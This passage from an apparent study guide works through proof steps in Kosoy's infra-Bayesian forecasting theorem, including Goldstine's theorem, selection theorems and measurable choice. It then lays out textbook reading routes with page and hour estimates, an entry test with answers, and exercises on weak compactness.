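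The gamblers still need prudent bets. Suppose the forecast μ is at KR distance r from an incomplete model M, and r is greater than some tolerance ε. Lemma C.3 then gives a Lipschitz function f of norm less than r − ε whose expectation under every measure in M exceeds its expectation under μ by more than ½r(r − ε).

Kosoy uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to separate μ from all points at distance less than r from M. The measures lie in the dual of the space of Lipschitz functions, and the separation uses the norm on that dual. The separating functional φ is therefore in the double dual. A gambler can only bet on a function on destinies, and φ needn't come from one.

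Goldstine's theorem closes this gap. By the theorem, the unit ball of a Banach space V is weak-\* dense in the unit ball of its double dual. That is, given φ in the double dual and finitely many elements of the dual, some element of V with no larger norm than φ takes nearly the same values on them. For example, let V be the space of sequences that tend to 0. Its dual consists of the summable sequences. The constant sequence 1, 1, 1, … is in the double dual but not in V, and it assigns each summable sequence its sum. Given finitely many summable sequences, some sequence 1, …, 1, 0, 0, … in V has enough ones to give nearly the same sums.

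Because ΔX is compact, every measure in it is close to one of finitely many measures, so a single function f can approximate φ on all of ΔX. The functional φ gives a margin of ¾r(r − ε), and the approximation reduces it by at most ⅛r(r − ε), which leaves more than the required ½r(r − ε).

Goldstine's theorem has no section of its own in Aliprantis and Border. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) proves it as Theorem 4.55, using the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. In Corollary 2.22, *James' weak compactness theorem* (2017) derives it from the bipolar theorem.

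Readers who know Sion's minimax theorem can skip both Goldstine and the double dual. One player chooses a Lipschitz function f of norm at most 1, and the other chooses a measure ν from the closure of M. The first player's payoff is ν(f) − μ(f). If the second player chooses first, their best choice is the measure closest to μ, and the payoff is r. Both sets are convex and compact (the functions under uniform distance, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem). By Sion's theorem, the order of play therefore doesn't change the payoff, so a single f achieves at least r against every measure in M. Multiplying f by ¾(r − ε) gives Lemma C.3.

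### Making the bet continuous

Lemma A.1 requires a bet that varies continuously with the forecast, but in Lemma C.3 the bet f is chosen separately for each forecast μ. For Lemma C.4, Kosoy uses a selection theorem from Yannelis and Prabhakar's *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces* (1983). By this theorem, a correspondence B from a metric space (or any paracompact Hausdorff space) to a topological vector space has a continuous selection if its values are nonempty and convex and, for each f, the set of points μ with f in B(μ) is open.

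The proof takes half a page. Suppose f₁ works for every p below 0.6 and f₂ works for every p above 0.4. We can use f₁ up to 0.4 and f₂ from 0.6, and shift the weight gradually from f₁ to f₂ in between. The weighted average works there too, because B(p) is convex. Continuous weights like these are called a *partition of unity*.

Kosoy describes the theorem as a variant of Michael's selection theorem. *Strong Klee-Andô Theorems through an Open Mapping Theorem for cone-valued multi-functions* (2016) states the usual form of Michael's theorem, which requires closed values in a Banach space. The sets in Lemma C.4 are defined by strict inequalities, so they are not closed. Michael also has a version that allows some non-closed sets, but Yannelis and Prabhakar point out that it fails if the Banach space isn't separable. Lipschitz functions on [0,1] form a nonseparable space, since |x − s| and |x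 − t| are at distance at least 2 whenever s ≠ t.

The usual form is still enough if we replace each set with its closure. This keeps the correspondence lower hemicontinuous and turns the strict inequalities into weak ones. The rest of the proof uses only the weak inequalities.

Kosoy's acknowledgments thank Michael Greinecker for pointing out the Yannelis–Prabhakar theorem, which comes from work on economies with infinitely many commodities. Khan and Uyanık (2020), in *The Yannelis–Prabhakar Theorem on Upper Semi-Continuous Selections in Paracompact Spaces*, trace it to Yannelis's 1983 doctoral dissertation. Vohra (2025), in *A General Fixed-Point Theorem for Correspondences*, credits the same selection theorem to Felix Browder (1968) and adapts the proof in Aliprantis and Border, one of the five books. The result is Theorem 17.63 in the third edition, in the section on continuous selectors,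 which readers of the other agent papers can skip.

### Why the histories need universally measurable sets

The updated model changes with the history, so the good bet must change too, and Lemma C.1 must show that it can be chosen measurably. The pairs of a history and a good bet form a Borel set. To apply the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, Kosoy takes an open set of bets and considers the set of histories that have a good bet in it. This set is again a projection, so it is analytic. It may not be Borel, because the projection is along the space of bets, which isn't compact, unlike the space of forecasts in Lemma A.2.

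For this reason, Kosoy gives the space of histories the σ-algebra of universally measurable sets from the start. The good pairs form a Borel set and every history has a good bet, so the Jankov–von Neumann theorem would give the selection without a check that the good bets for each history form a closed set.

The proof ends by assigning one gambler to each pair of a model on the list and a tolerance 1/k. If the true measure belongs to the model and the forecast is at distance r > 1/k from the updated model, the gambler's expected profit is at least ½r(r − 1/k). These profits tend to 0, so r eventually stays below any number greater than 1/k. This holds for every k, so r tends to 0. The list must be countable because the gamblers' weights must have a finite sum.

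### Observations from a finite alphabet

With finitely many possible observations, we can choose the forecast and the bets separately for each history, just as we could with actions. We then no longer need measurable selection in either place, or the universally measurable sets.

The bets are harder to make elementary, because there are still infinitely many destinies and the space of Lipschitz functions on them still has infinite dimension. We can avoid this by letting each gambler look only T observations ahead. With the metric from the copying example, ignoring later observations changes a KR distance by at most 2 · 2^(−T). For T = 10 that is about 0.002, which is small enough for a gambler with tolerance 0.01.

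The forecast for the next T observations is then a point μ in ordinary Euclidean space, and the updated model becomes a convex set there. Let C be its closure, let ν be the point of C nearest to μ, and let the bet be the vector v = ν − μ. For every ν′ in C,

v · (ν′ − μ) ≥ |v|²,

so the bet has a positive expected profit under every measure in the model. The nearest point moves continuously with μ, so the bet is also continuous. To keep it prudent, we multiply v by max(0, 1 − δ/|v|), which reduces the stake to zero when μ is within a small distance δ of C. If we look only at whether the next bit copies, C is the single point (1, 0) and v is (1 − p, p − 1), which amounts to a stake of 2(1 − p) on a copy.

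Finding an unwinnable forecast still requires a fixed-point theorem, but Brouwer's theorem for continuous functions is enough. Only finitely many gamblers have joined by any given round, so the merged bet depends on finitely many future observations. Let v(μ) now be the vector of that merged bet. We apply Brouwer's theorem to the function that sends μ to the probability distribution nearest to μ + v(μ). At a fixed point, no distribution gives the bet a higher expectation than μ does. If the gamblers bet only on the next bit, we need only the intermediate value theorem. The forecaster announces a probability at which the merged stake is zero or, if there is none, announces 0 or 1. *Defensive forecasting* by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) treats this one-bit case, and Kosoy cites it as a forerunner.

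The table gives the reading for each step and what replaces it when the alphabet is finite. Page numbers refer to the third edition of Aliprantis and Border, and section numbers refer to Kechris (1995) and the fifth edition of Durrett.

| Step | Theorem | Where to read | Finite alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1, unwinnable forecast | Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg | Aliprantis and Border, 581–584 | Brouwer |
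| A.2, measurable forecast | Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski | Kechris, 12.D | one choice per history |
| B.1, bounded winnings | optional stopping | Durrett, 4.8 | no change |
| C.2–C.3, bet against a wrong forecast | Hahn–Banach, Goldstine | Aliprantis and Border, 197–210; *Functional Analysis*, Theorem 4.55 | nearest point |
| C.4, continuous bet | Yannelis–Prabhakar | Aliprantis and Border, 65–68 and 587–590 | nearest point |
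| C.1, measurable bet | analytic sets, selection | Kechris, 14, 18.A and 29.B | one choice per history |

The martingale argument stays the same because a prudent bet can still lose. In the noisy-sensor model, for example, every observation is possible at every step, so a gambler can lose many times in a row. But some models, such as the copying model, only restrict which observations are possible. The set C then contains the point mass on each permitted outcome. By the inequality above, the bet v wins at least |v|² whichever permitted outcome occurs, so the gambler never loses and the proof needs no martingales. This case is a good one to read first because Brouwer's theorem is the only deep result it uses.

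## The order of reading

None of the five books is on the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which Vanessa Kosoy published in 2023 for people who want to study on their own to work on the agenda. Kosoy still uses the list with trainees and keeps it "more or less up-to-date". Two of its eight entries on general mathematics and theoretical computer science concern analysis or probability: chapters 1 to 4 of Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* and chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*. The other six cover computational complexity, lambda calculus, tree automata, information theory, game theory and category theory. Kosoy's forecasting paper appears only among the bonus items.

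The list gives no edition for Durrett, and the chapter numbers differ between editions. Chapters 4 to 6 cover random walks, martingales and Markov chains in the fourth edition, and martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems in the fifth. Either way, the reader learns martingales and Markov chains but misses weak convergence, which is in chapter 3 of both editions.

### Why the five books are missing

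Kosoy may expect readers to know the missing mathematics already or to look it up. The list has no measure theory textbook, and the recommended chapters of Durrett start well after the one on measures. Working with sets of measures requires measure theory, so Kosoy must be taking it for granted. The entry requirements in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) also suggest this. Applicants must have proved original theorems and are typically PhD students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Familiarity with the fields on the reading list only earns "bonus points".

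The five books may also matter less than their length suggests. The same post gives nine examples of research projects, and only two have credal sets in their titles. Others are about string machines, compositional control theory or algorithmic information theory. The regret papers of 2025 and 2026 mostly assume finitely many outcomes or a linear reward, and they need little topology.

Each explanation probably holds for some of the books. Nearly every paper uses weak convergence and the compactness of ΔX, so Kosoy is more likely to assume readers know them than to consider them unimportant. Descriptive set theory and optimal transport are probably missing because few projects need them. The absence of any single title is weak evidence, since Kosoy warns that many entries might not be the best sources and admits to not having read all of them cover to cover.

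Other teachers in the field ask for less. A six-week online course in learning theory taught by Gergely Szucs, who has worked with Kosoy, requires the mathematical proficiency of a mathematics major but not a degree (*Announcement*).

### Where readers get stuck

Some people who try to read about infra-Bayesianism have much less preparation than that. One commenter, who knew some linear algebra, got lost in topology just after the definition of an open set and asked whether there was an alternative to learning topology and measure theory in full. Another reader switched between twenty Wikipedia pages and still had trouble with the functional analysis, but got around this by assuming finitely many outcomes, which turns a measure into a point in ordinary space.

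The definition of an open set is easier to remember with destinies in mind. A set of destinies is open if every destiny in it has a finite history that proves it belongs to the set. For example, "seeds arrive at some step" is open because the history up to the first seeds proves it, but "seeds never arrive" is not open because no finite history rules out seeds later on. A function of the destiny is continuous if a long enough history determines its value as accurately as we like.

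### An entry test

Kosoy planned to send applicants for the 2025 programme a test with several mathematics problems, but the programme didn't run for lack of funding. Textbooks sometimes use self-checks instead. TU Berlin's *Prerequisites & Notation*, which precedes a chapter on measure theory, asks whether the reader can state Kolmogorov's axioms or define a random variable. Readers can easily answer yes without trying either task, so the six problems below require an argument or a number. Someone who is ready for the five books should be able to solve most of the problems on paper in about ten minutes each.

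1. **Open sets.** Let f be a continuous real function on a metric space. Show that the set where f > 0 is open. Does a continuous function always send open sets to open sets?
2. **Compactness.** Consider the continuous functions on [0,1] with values between −1 and 1, and let the distance between two of them be their largest difference. Is this space compact?
3. **Product topology.** Let eₙ be the infinite sequence with a 1 in place n and 0 everywhere else. Does e₁, e₂, e₃, … converge in the product topology? Does it converge if the distance between two sequences is the largest difference between their terms?
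4. **Dominated convergence.** Let fₙ be n on the interval (0, 1/n) and 0 on the rest of [0,1]. Compare the limit of the integrals with the integral of the limit, and explain why the dominated convergence theorem doesn't apply. Then find the limit of the integral of n·sin(x/n) over [0,1].
5. **Dual space.** For continuous f on [0,1], let L(f) be the integral of f minus f(0). Which signed measure represents L? What is the norm of L, and does any f with values between −1 and 1 attain it?
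6. **Martingales.** Let Sₙ be the total after n independent fair bets that each win or lose 1. Show that Sₙ² − n is a martingale.

The answers are:

1. If f(x) = c > 0, then f differs from c by less than c on some ball around x, so it is positive there. A continuous function needn't send open sets to open sets. For example, x² sends (−1, 1) to [0, 1).
2. No. The functions x, x², x³, … converge at each point to a function that is 0 below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. If a subsequence converged in this distance, it would have the same limit, but uniform limits of continuous functions are continuous.
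3. It converges to the zero sequence in the product topology, because each coordinate is eventually 0. It does not converge in the other distance, because any two of the sequences are at distance 1.
4. Every integral is 1, while fₙ tends to 0 at each point, so the integral of the limit is 0. The theorem requires an integrable function that is at least as large as every fₙ. Any such function is at least 1/x − 1, whose integral is infinite. In the second part, n·sin(x/n) tends to x and never exceeds it, so the limit is 1/2.
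5. The measure is length minus a point mass at 0, and the norm is 2. If f rises in a straight line from −1 at 0 to 1 at 1/n and then stays at 1, L(f) = 2 − 1/n. No f attains 2, because it would need an average of 1, which forces a continuous f to equal 1 everywhere, including at 0.
6. Let the next bet pay X. Given the past, the expectation of (Sₙ + X)² is Sₙ² + 1, because 2SₙX averages to 0 and X² is always 1. Subtracting n + 1 gives Sₙ² − n.

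The problems on compactness and martingales matter most for the regret papers with finitely many outcomes. A reader of proofs about credal sets over destinies should be able to do the first five problems. The dual space problem comes up only in the second half of that route.

### A book for each gap

Carothers's *Real Analysis* (2000) is the best book for filling gaps in knowledge of open sets or compactness. It opens with a review of calculus and then covers metric spaces in short chapters. Chapters 3 to 5, 7 and 8, about 80 pages, cover metrics, open and closed sets, continuity, completeness and compactness. Someone who knows that closed bounded sets of numbers are compact, but not why closed bounded sets of functions may not be, can go directly to chapters 10 and 11.

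Carothers concentrates on metric spaces, so the reader needs another source for the product topology. Garling's *A Course in Mathematical Analysis* covers product topologies and product metrics on pages 361–369 of its second volume. The section on product metrics is the useful one for studying destinies, because a destiny is an infinite sequence of pairs and the distance between two destinies is a product metric.

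Readers can learn dominated convergence from Axler's *Measure, Integration & Real Analysis* (2020), which is free and suits self-study. Chapters 2 and 3, on measures and integration, total about 90 pages. Axler assumes an undergraduate course in real analysis and provides a free supplement for reviewing it. The PDF on the book's own site is better than Springer's because it includes later corrections, according to Axler's list of errata. Chapter 9 covers signed measures, which the infra-Bayesian sequence of 2020 uses from the start. The book's Riesz theorem is the one about Hilbert spaces, so readers need another source for the Riesz theorem that turns expectations into measures.

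Kreyszig is the right book for the dual space problem. Sections 2.6 to 2.10 introduce linear functionals and dual spaces, 4.1 to 4.4 cover the Hahn–Banach theorem and the functionals on C[a,b], and 4.8 and 4.9 cover weak and weak-\* convergence. These sections total about 80 pages. Kosoy recommends all of the first four chapters, but a reader who is only preparing for the agent papers can skip chapter 3, which is also about 80 pages. It covers Hilbert spaces, and none of the sixteen theorems that the papers cite by name is about them.

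*Resources*, an annotated list of mathematics books hosted by the University of Alberta, calls Kreyszig the best introduction to functional analysis and notes that the book contains no measure theory. It recommends David Williams's *Probability with Martingales* as a first book on probability. Chapters 9 and 10 of Williams, about 25 pages, are enough for the martingale problem. The list also advises people who are only curious about probability to learn measure theory from a probability book, because pure measure theory "can be dry". That is good advice for the regret papers, but it is less suitable for infradistributions because they involve signed measures, which a first probability course usually leaves out.

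Filling every gap takes about 285 pages. Anyone who can read dense proofs can instead read about 160 pages of Gerald Folland's *Real Analysis* (second edition, 1999): chapters 1 and 2 on measures and integration, chapter 4 on topology, chapter 5 on functional analysis and chapter 7 on the Riesz theorem for measures. *Resources* treats Folland mainly as a reference book. It also calls the topology chapters in analysis books "more than enough", so a separate topology textbook is unnecessary.

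### Route A: the regret papers

This route is for following *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* and the robust-bandits paper of October 2026. Aryal and colleagues' working agent requires only linear algebra and elementary probability, so it makes sense to read their paper before any book. Part two of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the vocabulary of policies, regret and learnability.

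| Read | For | Pages (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| *Bandit Algorithms*, chapters 2–5 | histories, martingales, concentration | 60 |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, chapter 7 | a first regret bound | 13 |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, chapter 14 | telling distributions apart | 10 |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, chapter 26 | convex sets and functions | 11 |
| Komiya's proof | Sion's minimax theorem | 3 |
| Aliprantis and Border, 109–118 | Hausdorff distance | 10 |
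| *Bandit Algorithms*, chapter 21 | John's ellipsoid theorem | 6 |
| **Total** | | **113** |

Chapter 5 gives bounds on how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its mean. Azuma's inequality comes from applying the same kind of bound one round at a time, conditional on the past, so readers need the martingales in chapter 3 first. Komiya's proof comes after chapter 26 because readers need some familiarity with convex functions to follow it. Hausdorff distance can wait until Appel and Kosoy move from finite to infinite hypothesis classes. John's theorem comes last because Appel and Kosoy use it only to improve a bound they already have.

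Readers also need the decision-estimation coefficient, which none of these chapters covers. Kosoy's list includes a 2023 paper on it by Foster, Golowich and Han, which is best read just before Appel and Kosoy.

Kosoy's list recommends much more of *Bandit Algorithms* (parts II, III, V and VIII), mostly because its purpose is different. Someone who wants to find new regret proofs needs to have seen many of them, beyond knowing the inequalities needed to follow one. Part V, on contextual and linear bandits, is the most useful next step for extending Kosoy and Pathak's work.

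Readers on this route can also try part four of Gelb's sequence. It covers Markov decision processes in which a credal set replaces each transition probability, and gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy when the number of steps is finite.

### Route B: credal sets over destinies

The second route prepares readers to prove results about beliefs over infinite histories. It has two halves, and readers can reasonably stop after the first. It uses the selections from Aliprantis and Border listed in the section on their book, but in a different order.

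| Read | For | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Aliprantis and Border, selections from chapter 3 | compact metric spaces, Hausdorff distance | 31 |
| Billingsley, sections 1, 2 and 5, and the Prokhorov metric | weak convergence, compactness of ΔX | 27 |
| Aliprantis and Border, 555–570 | correspondences, Berge's theorem | 16 |
| **Subtotal: enough for credal sets** | | **74** |
| Aliprantis and Border, selections from chapter 2 | general topological spaces | 26 |
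| Aliprantis and Border, selections from chapter 5 | separation theorems, dual pairs | 37 |
| Aliprantis and Border, selections from chapter 6 | norms, duals, weak-\* topology | 15 |
| Gigli, first eight pages | Riesz representation theorem | 8 |
| Aliprantis and Border, selections from chapter 7 | support functionals | 15 |
| **Total: enough for infradistributions** | | **175** |

Metric spaces come first, although Aliprantis and Border begin with general topological spaces. The destinies, the probability measures on them, and the credal sets each form a metric space. General topology becomes necessary only for the vector space of all signed measures, because no metric gives its weak-\* topology. Chapters 3 and 17 state some results for topological spaces, but on a first reading a reader can safely read "topological space" as "metric space" and "net" as "sequence".

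Billingsley comes before correspondences because Berge's theorem needs compact credal sets, and their compactness comes from that of ΔX.

In the second half, the separation theorem comes before the Riesz theorem because the separation theorem alone is enough to distinguish two credal sets. Appel's duality for infradistributions requires both theorems.

After the first 74 pages, a reader is ready for part three of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only credal sets. Part five goes beyond credal sets and formalises Newcomb's problem and similar ones for an agent that faces them repeatedly. It is better read after the second half, alongside the 2020 sequence.

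### Route C: continuous observations

The third route starts where Route B ends and leads to Kosoy's forecasting theorem.

| Read | For | Pages (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Aliprantis and Border, 577–584 | fixed points | 8 |
| Durrett, fifth edition, 4.1, 4.2, 4.6 and 4.8 | conditional expectation, optional stopping | 25 |
| Kallenberg, "Conditioning and Disintegration" | kernels, measures on destinies | 20 |
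| Aliprantis and Border, start of chapter 18 | measurable selection with compact sets | 15 |
| Kechris, the selections to read closely | analytic sets, selection without compactness | 38 |
| Bertsekas's appendix | a two-stage control problem | 12 |
| **Added to Route B** | | **118** |
| **Total with Route B** | | **293** |

Durrett comes before Kallenberg because a conditional distribution is a way of choosing the conditional probabilities of all events at once. Someone who has never computed a conditional expectation will find Kallenberg's chapter very hard. Chapter 18 of Aliprantis and Border builds on the correspondences in chapter 17, so readers of Route B can begin it without more preparation.

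In Kechris, section 29.B is best read straight after section 14, because the selection theorem in 18.A then immediately gives a universally measurable function.

Many readers can leave out part of this route. Where the measurable maximum theorem in chapter 18 of Aliprantis and Border applies, they can postpone Kechris and Bertsekas, which saves 50 pages. Readers who only want to condition on continuous observations, and don't need infradistributions, can skip the second half of Route B, which saves another 101 pages.

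### How long the routes take

Stockholm University's *Tips on how to read the coursebook* advises students to read the text several times, aiming for a deeper understanding each time. The estimates below assume three pages an hour, which allows time for a quick first reading, a slow check of each proof and an attempt to reconstruct it. No one has measured this rate for these books, so the table also includes a slower and a faster rate.

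| Reading | Pages | Hours at 2 pages/hour | Hours at 3 | Hours at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 113 | 57 | 38 | 23 |
| Route B, credal sets only | 74 | 37 | 25 | 15 |
| Route B, complete | 175 | 88 | 58 | 35 |
| Route C, including Route B | 293 | 147 | 98 | 59 |
| All gaps in the entry test | 285 | 143 | 95 | 57 |

The hours don't include exercises or the agent papers. At six hours a week and three pages an hour, the complete Route B takes about ten weeks. Carothers and Axler should go faster than three pages an hour, and Kechris and Kallenberg slower.

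Someone who fails the whole entry test will spend longer on the preparation than on Route B itself. It may be better to study only compactness and martingales, about 105 pages, and start with Route A. This leads to current research sooner and lets the reader judge whether the subject is worth the other 180 pages of preparation.

### One large book or several extracts

Aliprantis and Border could replace almost everything else in Route B. Chapters 14 and 15 contain the Riesz theorem and the compactness of ΔX, and a reader can reach both in about 22 pages (487–498 and 505–514). These would replace the 35 pages from Billingsley and Gigli and shorten the route from 175 pages to 162.

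A single book also uses consistent terms, so the reader doesn't have to translate between different names for weak convergence. Its proofs cite earlier theorems by number, so the reader can turn back and check the exact assumptions. A reader who uses several books has to check that a theorem proved for separable metric spaces in one covers the space used in another.

The drawback of using only Aliprantis and Border is that they prove the compactness of ΔX with functional analysis, so chapters 2, 5 and 6 have to come first. A reader then reaches Berge's theorem for credal sets after 147 pages. With Billingsley it takes 74, because his proof of compactness uses metric spaces and measures but no dual spaces. The difference is about 24 hours of reading at the assumed rate, and it comes when a newcomer is most likely to give up.

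The mixed route is therefore better for most people. Using one book makes more sense for readers who have already taken functional analysis, since they can skip most of the 147 pages and still have consistent notation. It also makes more sense for the preparatory reading than for the routes themselves, because Folland's 160 pages replace extracts from four books, and beginners have the most trouble noticing when two authors define the same word differently.

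### Books first or a paper first

Researchers who give advice on this mostly oppose finishing the textbooks first. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, written for people who want to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, encourages them to skip back and forth between the basics and the research, and not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". The mathematician Ravi Vakil, in a passage reproduced in *How does understanding happen?*, argues that mathematics is too rich to learn systematically, and that anyone who waits to master one topic before starting the next will never get anywhere. He has students pick up words at talks long before they know the definitions. They have to fill in the definitions later, but by then they have some sense of how the ideas fit together.

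Kosoy's mentorship plan also had participants start research early. They would choose a project during a programme of about three months, with the reading list and video lectures as teaching materials. In a typical project, they would take an existing idea and explain it in more detail or more rigorously, possibly adding some basic results of their own. Someone studying alone could do the same with one lemma from Gelb's posts.

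Soares also quotes Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, who tells people who ask what mathematics to study that the introductory class in every subfield has helped him, and the later classes much less. This supports reading opening chapters from several books rather than one book to the end. Garrabrant also advises them to "learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems". Following that advice would mean moving the eight pages on fixed points from Route C to the beginning, which is possible for a reader who learns the Euclidean versions of the theorems first.

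The strongest reason to begin with books is that the theory is hard to learn at the same time as its background. Its founders, Diffractor and Vanessa, warn that their sequence requires loading "a tower of novel concepts that build on each other" and that nobody can read it in a single sitting. A reader new to both the theory and its background has to learn two such sets of concepts at once, and can't tell which set a difficulty comes from.

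Looking things up also works only when the paper uses the right term in its usual sense. A reader who looks up "weak topology" for the 2020 sequence, or "total variation distance" for Gelb's posts, can end up with the wrong definition.

A second limitation is that readers can look up only what a paper names. A reader who doesn't know that the compactness of ΔX needs a proof will pass over the sentence in which Appel and Kosoy assume it.

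The 74 pages in the first half of Route B cover the ideas that papers use without naming, so they are worth reading before any paper about destinies. Most of the rest of Route B can wait until a paper cites it. In Route A, the chapters on martingales and concentration are worth reading first for the same reason, and the reader can look up Sion's and John's theorems when they appear.

A proof that needs a measurable choice looks complete even if the choice isn't shown to be measurable, so anyone who plans to write new proofs with continuous observations should finish Route C first. Kosoy's forecasting paper can be read before Route C, because its lemmas state their measurability conditions.

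A good way to begin Route B is to try reading a proof before learning the topology it uses. Gelb's *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* shows in a few lines that a credal set over destinies varies continuously with the policy. The last steps involve the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, the weak topology and the Hausdorff topology. After an hour, most newcomers will understand the proof as far as the statement that two policies agree up to time T, but not these three terms. The first half of Route B covers the weak and Hausdorff topologies, and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric requires little more than its definition. After 74 pages of reading, newcomers can return to the proof and write out the missing steps.

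## Testing what has been learned

A newcomer who writes out the missing steps of Gelb's proof has no one to check them. Rereading the proof is a poor test of understanding, because people can follow every line of an argument they couldn't repair. Changing one hypothesis and working out which step fails reveals more.

*ProofPaths* (Hariri and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an AI system that uses this technique to interview students about their homework, though the technique also works on paper. In their example, a student fits a linear model correctly but justifies the answer by saying that every quadratic loss has exactly one minimiser. The follow-up question adds a second copy of one column of the data. The coefficients (2/3, 5/3, 0) and (0, 5/3, 2/3) now fit equally well, so the student's explanation was wrong. Hariri and Chaudhary wrote this exchange as an illustration, and they have tested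 only the software's rules, not whether students learn from using it.

### An exercise on weak compactness

Let C be a credal set over destinies, with finitely many actions and observations. Suppose that under every measure in C, seeds eventually arrive with probability 1. Show that there is a single T such that every measure in C gives probability at least 0.99 to seeds arriving within the first T steps.

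If the feeder gives seeds with probability at least 0.3 at each step, whatever happened before, T = 13 is enough because 0.7¹³ is about 0.0097. In general we have no such formula and need compactness.

1. Suppose no T works. Let N_T be the event "no seeds in the first T steps". Then for every T, some measure μ_T in C gives N_T probability above 0.01.
2. C is a closed subset of a compact space, so some subsequence of μ₁, μ₂, … converges weakly to a measure μ in C.
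3. Fix S. For T ≥ S, the event N_T is contained in N_S, so μ_T(N_S) is above 0.01. N_S depends on only S steps, so its probability converges along the subsequence, and μ(N_S) is at least 0.01.
4. This holds for every S. As S grows, the events N_S shrink to "seeds never arrive", so μ gives that event probability at least 0.01. This contradicts the assumption about C.

Now change the hypotheses one at a time.

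- **C isn't closed.** Let C contain all finite mixtures of point masses on destinies whose first seeds come at step 1, 2, 3, and so on. No T works. Step 2 fails because the limit can lie outside C.
- **There are infinitely many observations.** Suppose the first observation is a whole number n, and the first seeds come exactly n steps later. The measures on such destinies form a closed convex set, but again no T works. Step 2 fails because some sequences have no convergent subsequence.
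- **C isn't convex.** The proof never uses convexity, so the result holds for every closed set of measures. An unused hypothesis can also be the sign of a gap, so it is worth going back over the steps.
- **Seeds stop instead of starting.** Suppose that under every measure in C, seeds eventually stop with probability 1. There may be no T by which they have stopped with probability 0.99. For a counterexample, let C contain every measure on destinies with at most one arrival of seeds. Step 3 fails because "seeds arrive after step S" depends on infinitely many steps.

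*Compactify No More?*, a short note on Prokhorov's theorem, suggests an easier warm-up. Each measure in a sequence puts all its mass on 100 points of a compact space. We can choose a subsequence along which the 100 positions and 100 masses all converge, and their limits define the limit measure. A learner can then ask whether the limit measure still has 100 points. It may have fewer, because points can merge.

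### The Infra-Exercises

Appel's *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022) is a problem sheet in which readers work out much of the basic theory of infradistributions for themselves. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Appel wrote the sheet because the existing posts don't prepare readers to develop their own proofs, and he expects readers to remember more from solving problems than from reading the posts.

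The problems begin with functions on the real line. The reader shows that a function which preserves mixtures is a linear function plus a constant, and then that a continuous concave function is the infimum of the straight lines above it. If the function also never decreases, has slope at most 1 and is nonnegative at 0, the lines have the same properties. Later problems replace numbers with payoffs, and lines with measures that are each paired with a constant. The last result is the duality between worst-case values and sets of such measures, so the sheet fits best just after the separation theorem in Route B.

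The sheet defines infima and vector spaces, but it assumes the reader can write a proof. One commenter warned that people without this skill could get stuck or think they had proved something when they hadn't.

A solution in the same comments shows how easily this happens. To separate a closed convex set S from a point v outside it, the solution takes the point of S nearest to v as the origin. For any w in S, it then projects v onto the line through 0 and w. According to the solution, if the projection is no longer than w, it is a mixture of 0 and w and therefore lies in S. But the projection can fall on the other side of 0. For example, if S = [−10, 0], v = 1 and w = −5, the projection is v itself, which is outside S.

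Using the points tw for small positive t repairs the argument. These points do lie in S, so they are no closer to v than 0 is. Expanding |v − tw|² ≥ |v|² gives 2(v · w) ≤ t|w|², and letting t shrink to 0 gives v · w ≤ 0. Checking only the conclusion wouldn't have revealed the error, because the theorem is true, but trying the argument on an interval takes just a minute.

### Other exercises

Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised a course on statistical learning theory whose recordings, lecture notes and homework are online. The recordings include discussions of the homework, so a reader can attempt a problem and then hear others work through it. The course is better preparation for the regret papers than for the topology of credal sets.

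Of the five books, Kechris has the most useful exercises, with over 400 spread through the text, though many are hard for a beginner. Bogachev also has a large number, many with hints, but mixes them with supplementary results at the ends of chapters. Billingsley has short problem sets after many sections. Villani has relatively few exercises, and his earlier *Topics in Optimal Transportation* is better for practice because its last chapter consists of problems. Aliprantis and Border is the weakest of the five for exercises, so its readers have to make their own by covering up proofs and removing hypotheses.

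For Route C, the lecture notes *Topology as a powerful helper* are a gentler start than Kechris. In sixteen pages, they go from metric spaces to the theorem that analytic sets are universally measurable, and they include hints for the exercises.

### Typical failures

| Stage | Failure | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Regret proofs | applying Azuma's inequality to bets that depend on their own outcome | the proof doesn't state what the agent knew when it chose |
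| Compactness | taking a convergent subsequence in any bounded space | the proof would work unchanged with infinitely many observations |
| Weak convergence | assuming that the probability of every event converges | the reader can't name an event whose probability jumps in the limit |
| Correspondences | confusing upper and lower hemicontinuity | the reader knows both definitions but not which one gives a best policy |
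| Duality | leaving the topology unspecified | the reader accepts m ↦ m({1}) as a continuous map |
| Measurable selection | choosing a point for each x and then integrating | "pick a worst measure for each policy" comes just before an average over policies |

Published definitions contain slips too. In a post on credal sets, Gelb defined a deterministic policy only on the histories that can occur under it, and described the set of these policies as a subset of a product space with one copy of the action set for each history. A commenter asked how a subset of that space could include policies that are undefined on some histories. Each point of the product assigns an action to every history, including those that the policy rules out. If a bird's policy starts with Lever 1, its action after the history "Lever 2, seeds" makes no difference. Many points therefore describe the same policy, so the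 right construction, as was agreed in the reply, is a *quotient*, which treats all of those points as one.

The policies can still form a closed subset of a different product, as noted in the reply. One way to do this is to add a symbol to the action set that means "this history can't occur". Whether a history can occur depends on the policy's choices at finitely many earlier histories, so the condition still holds in the limit. The space of policies is therefore still compact, and a best policy still exists.

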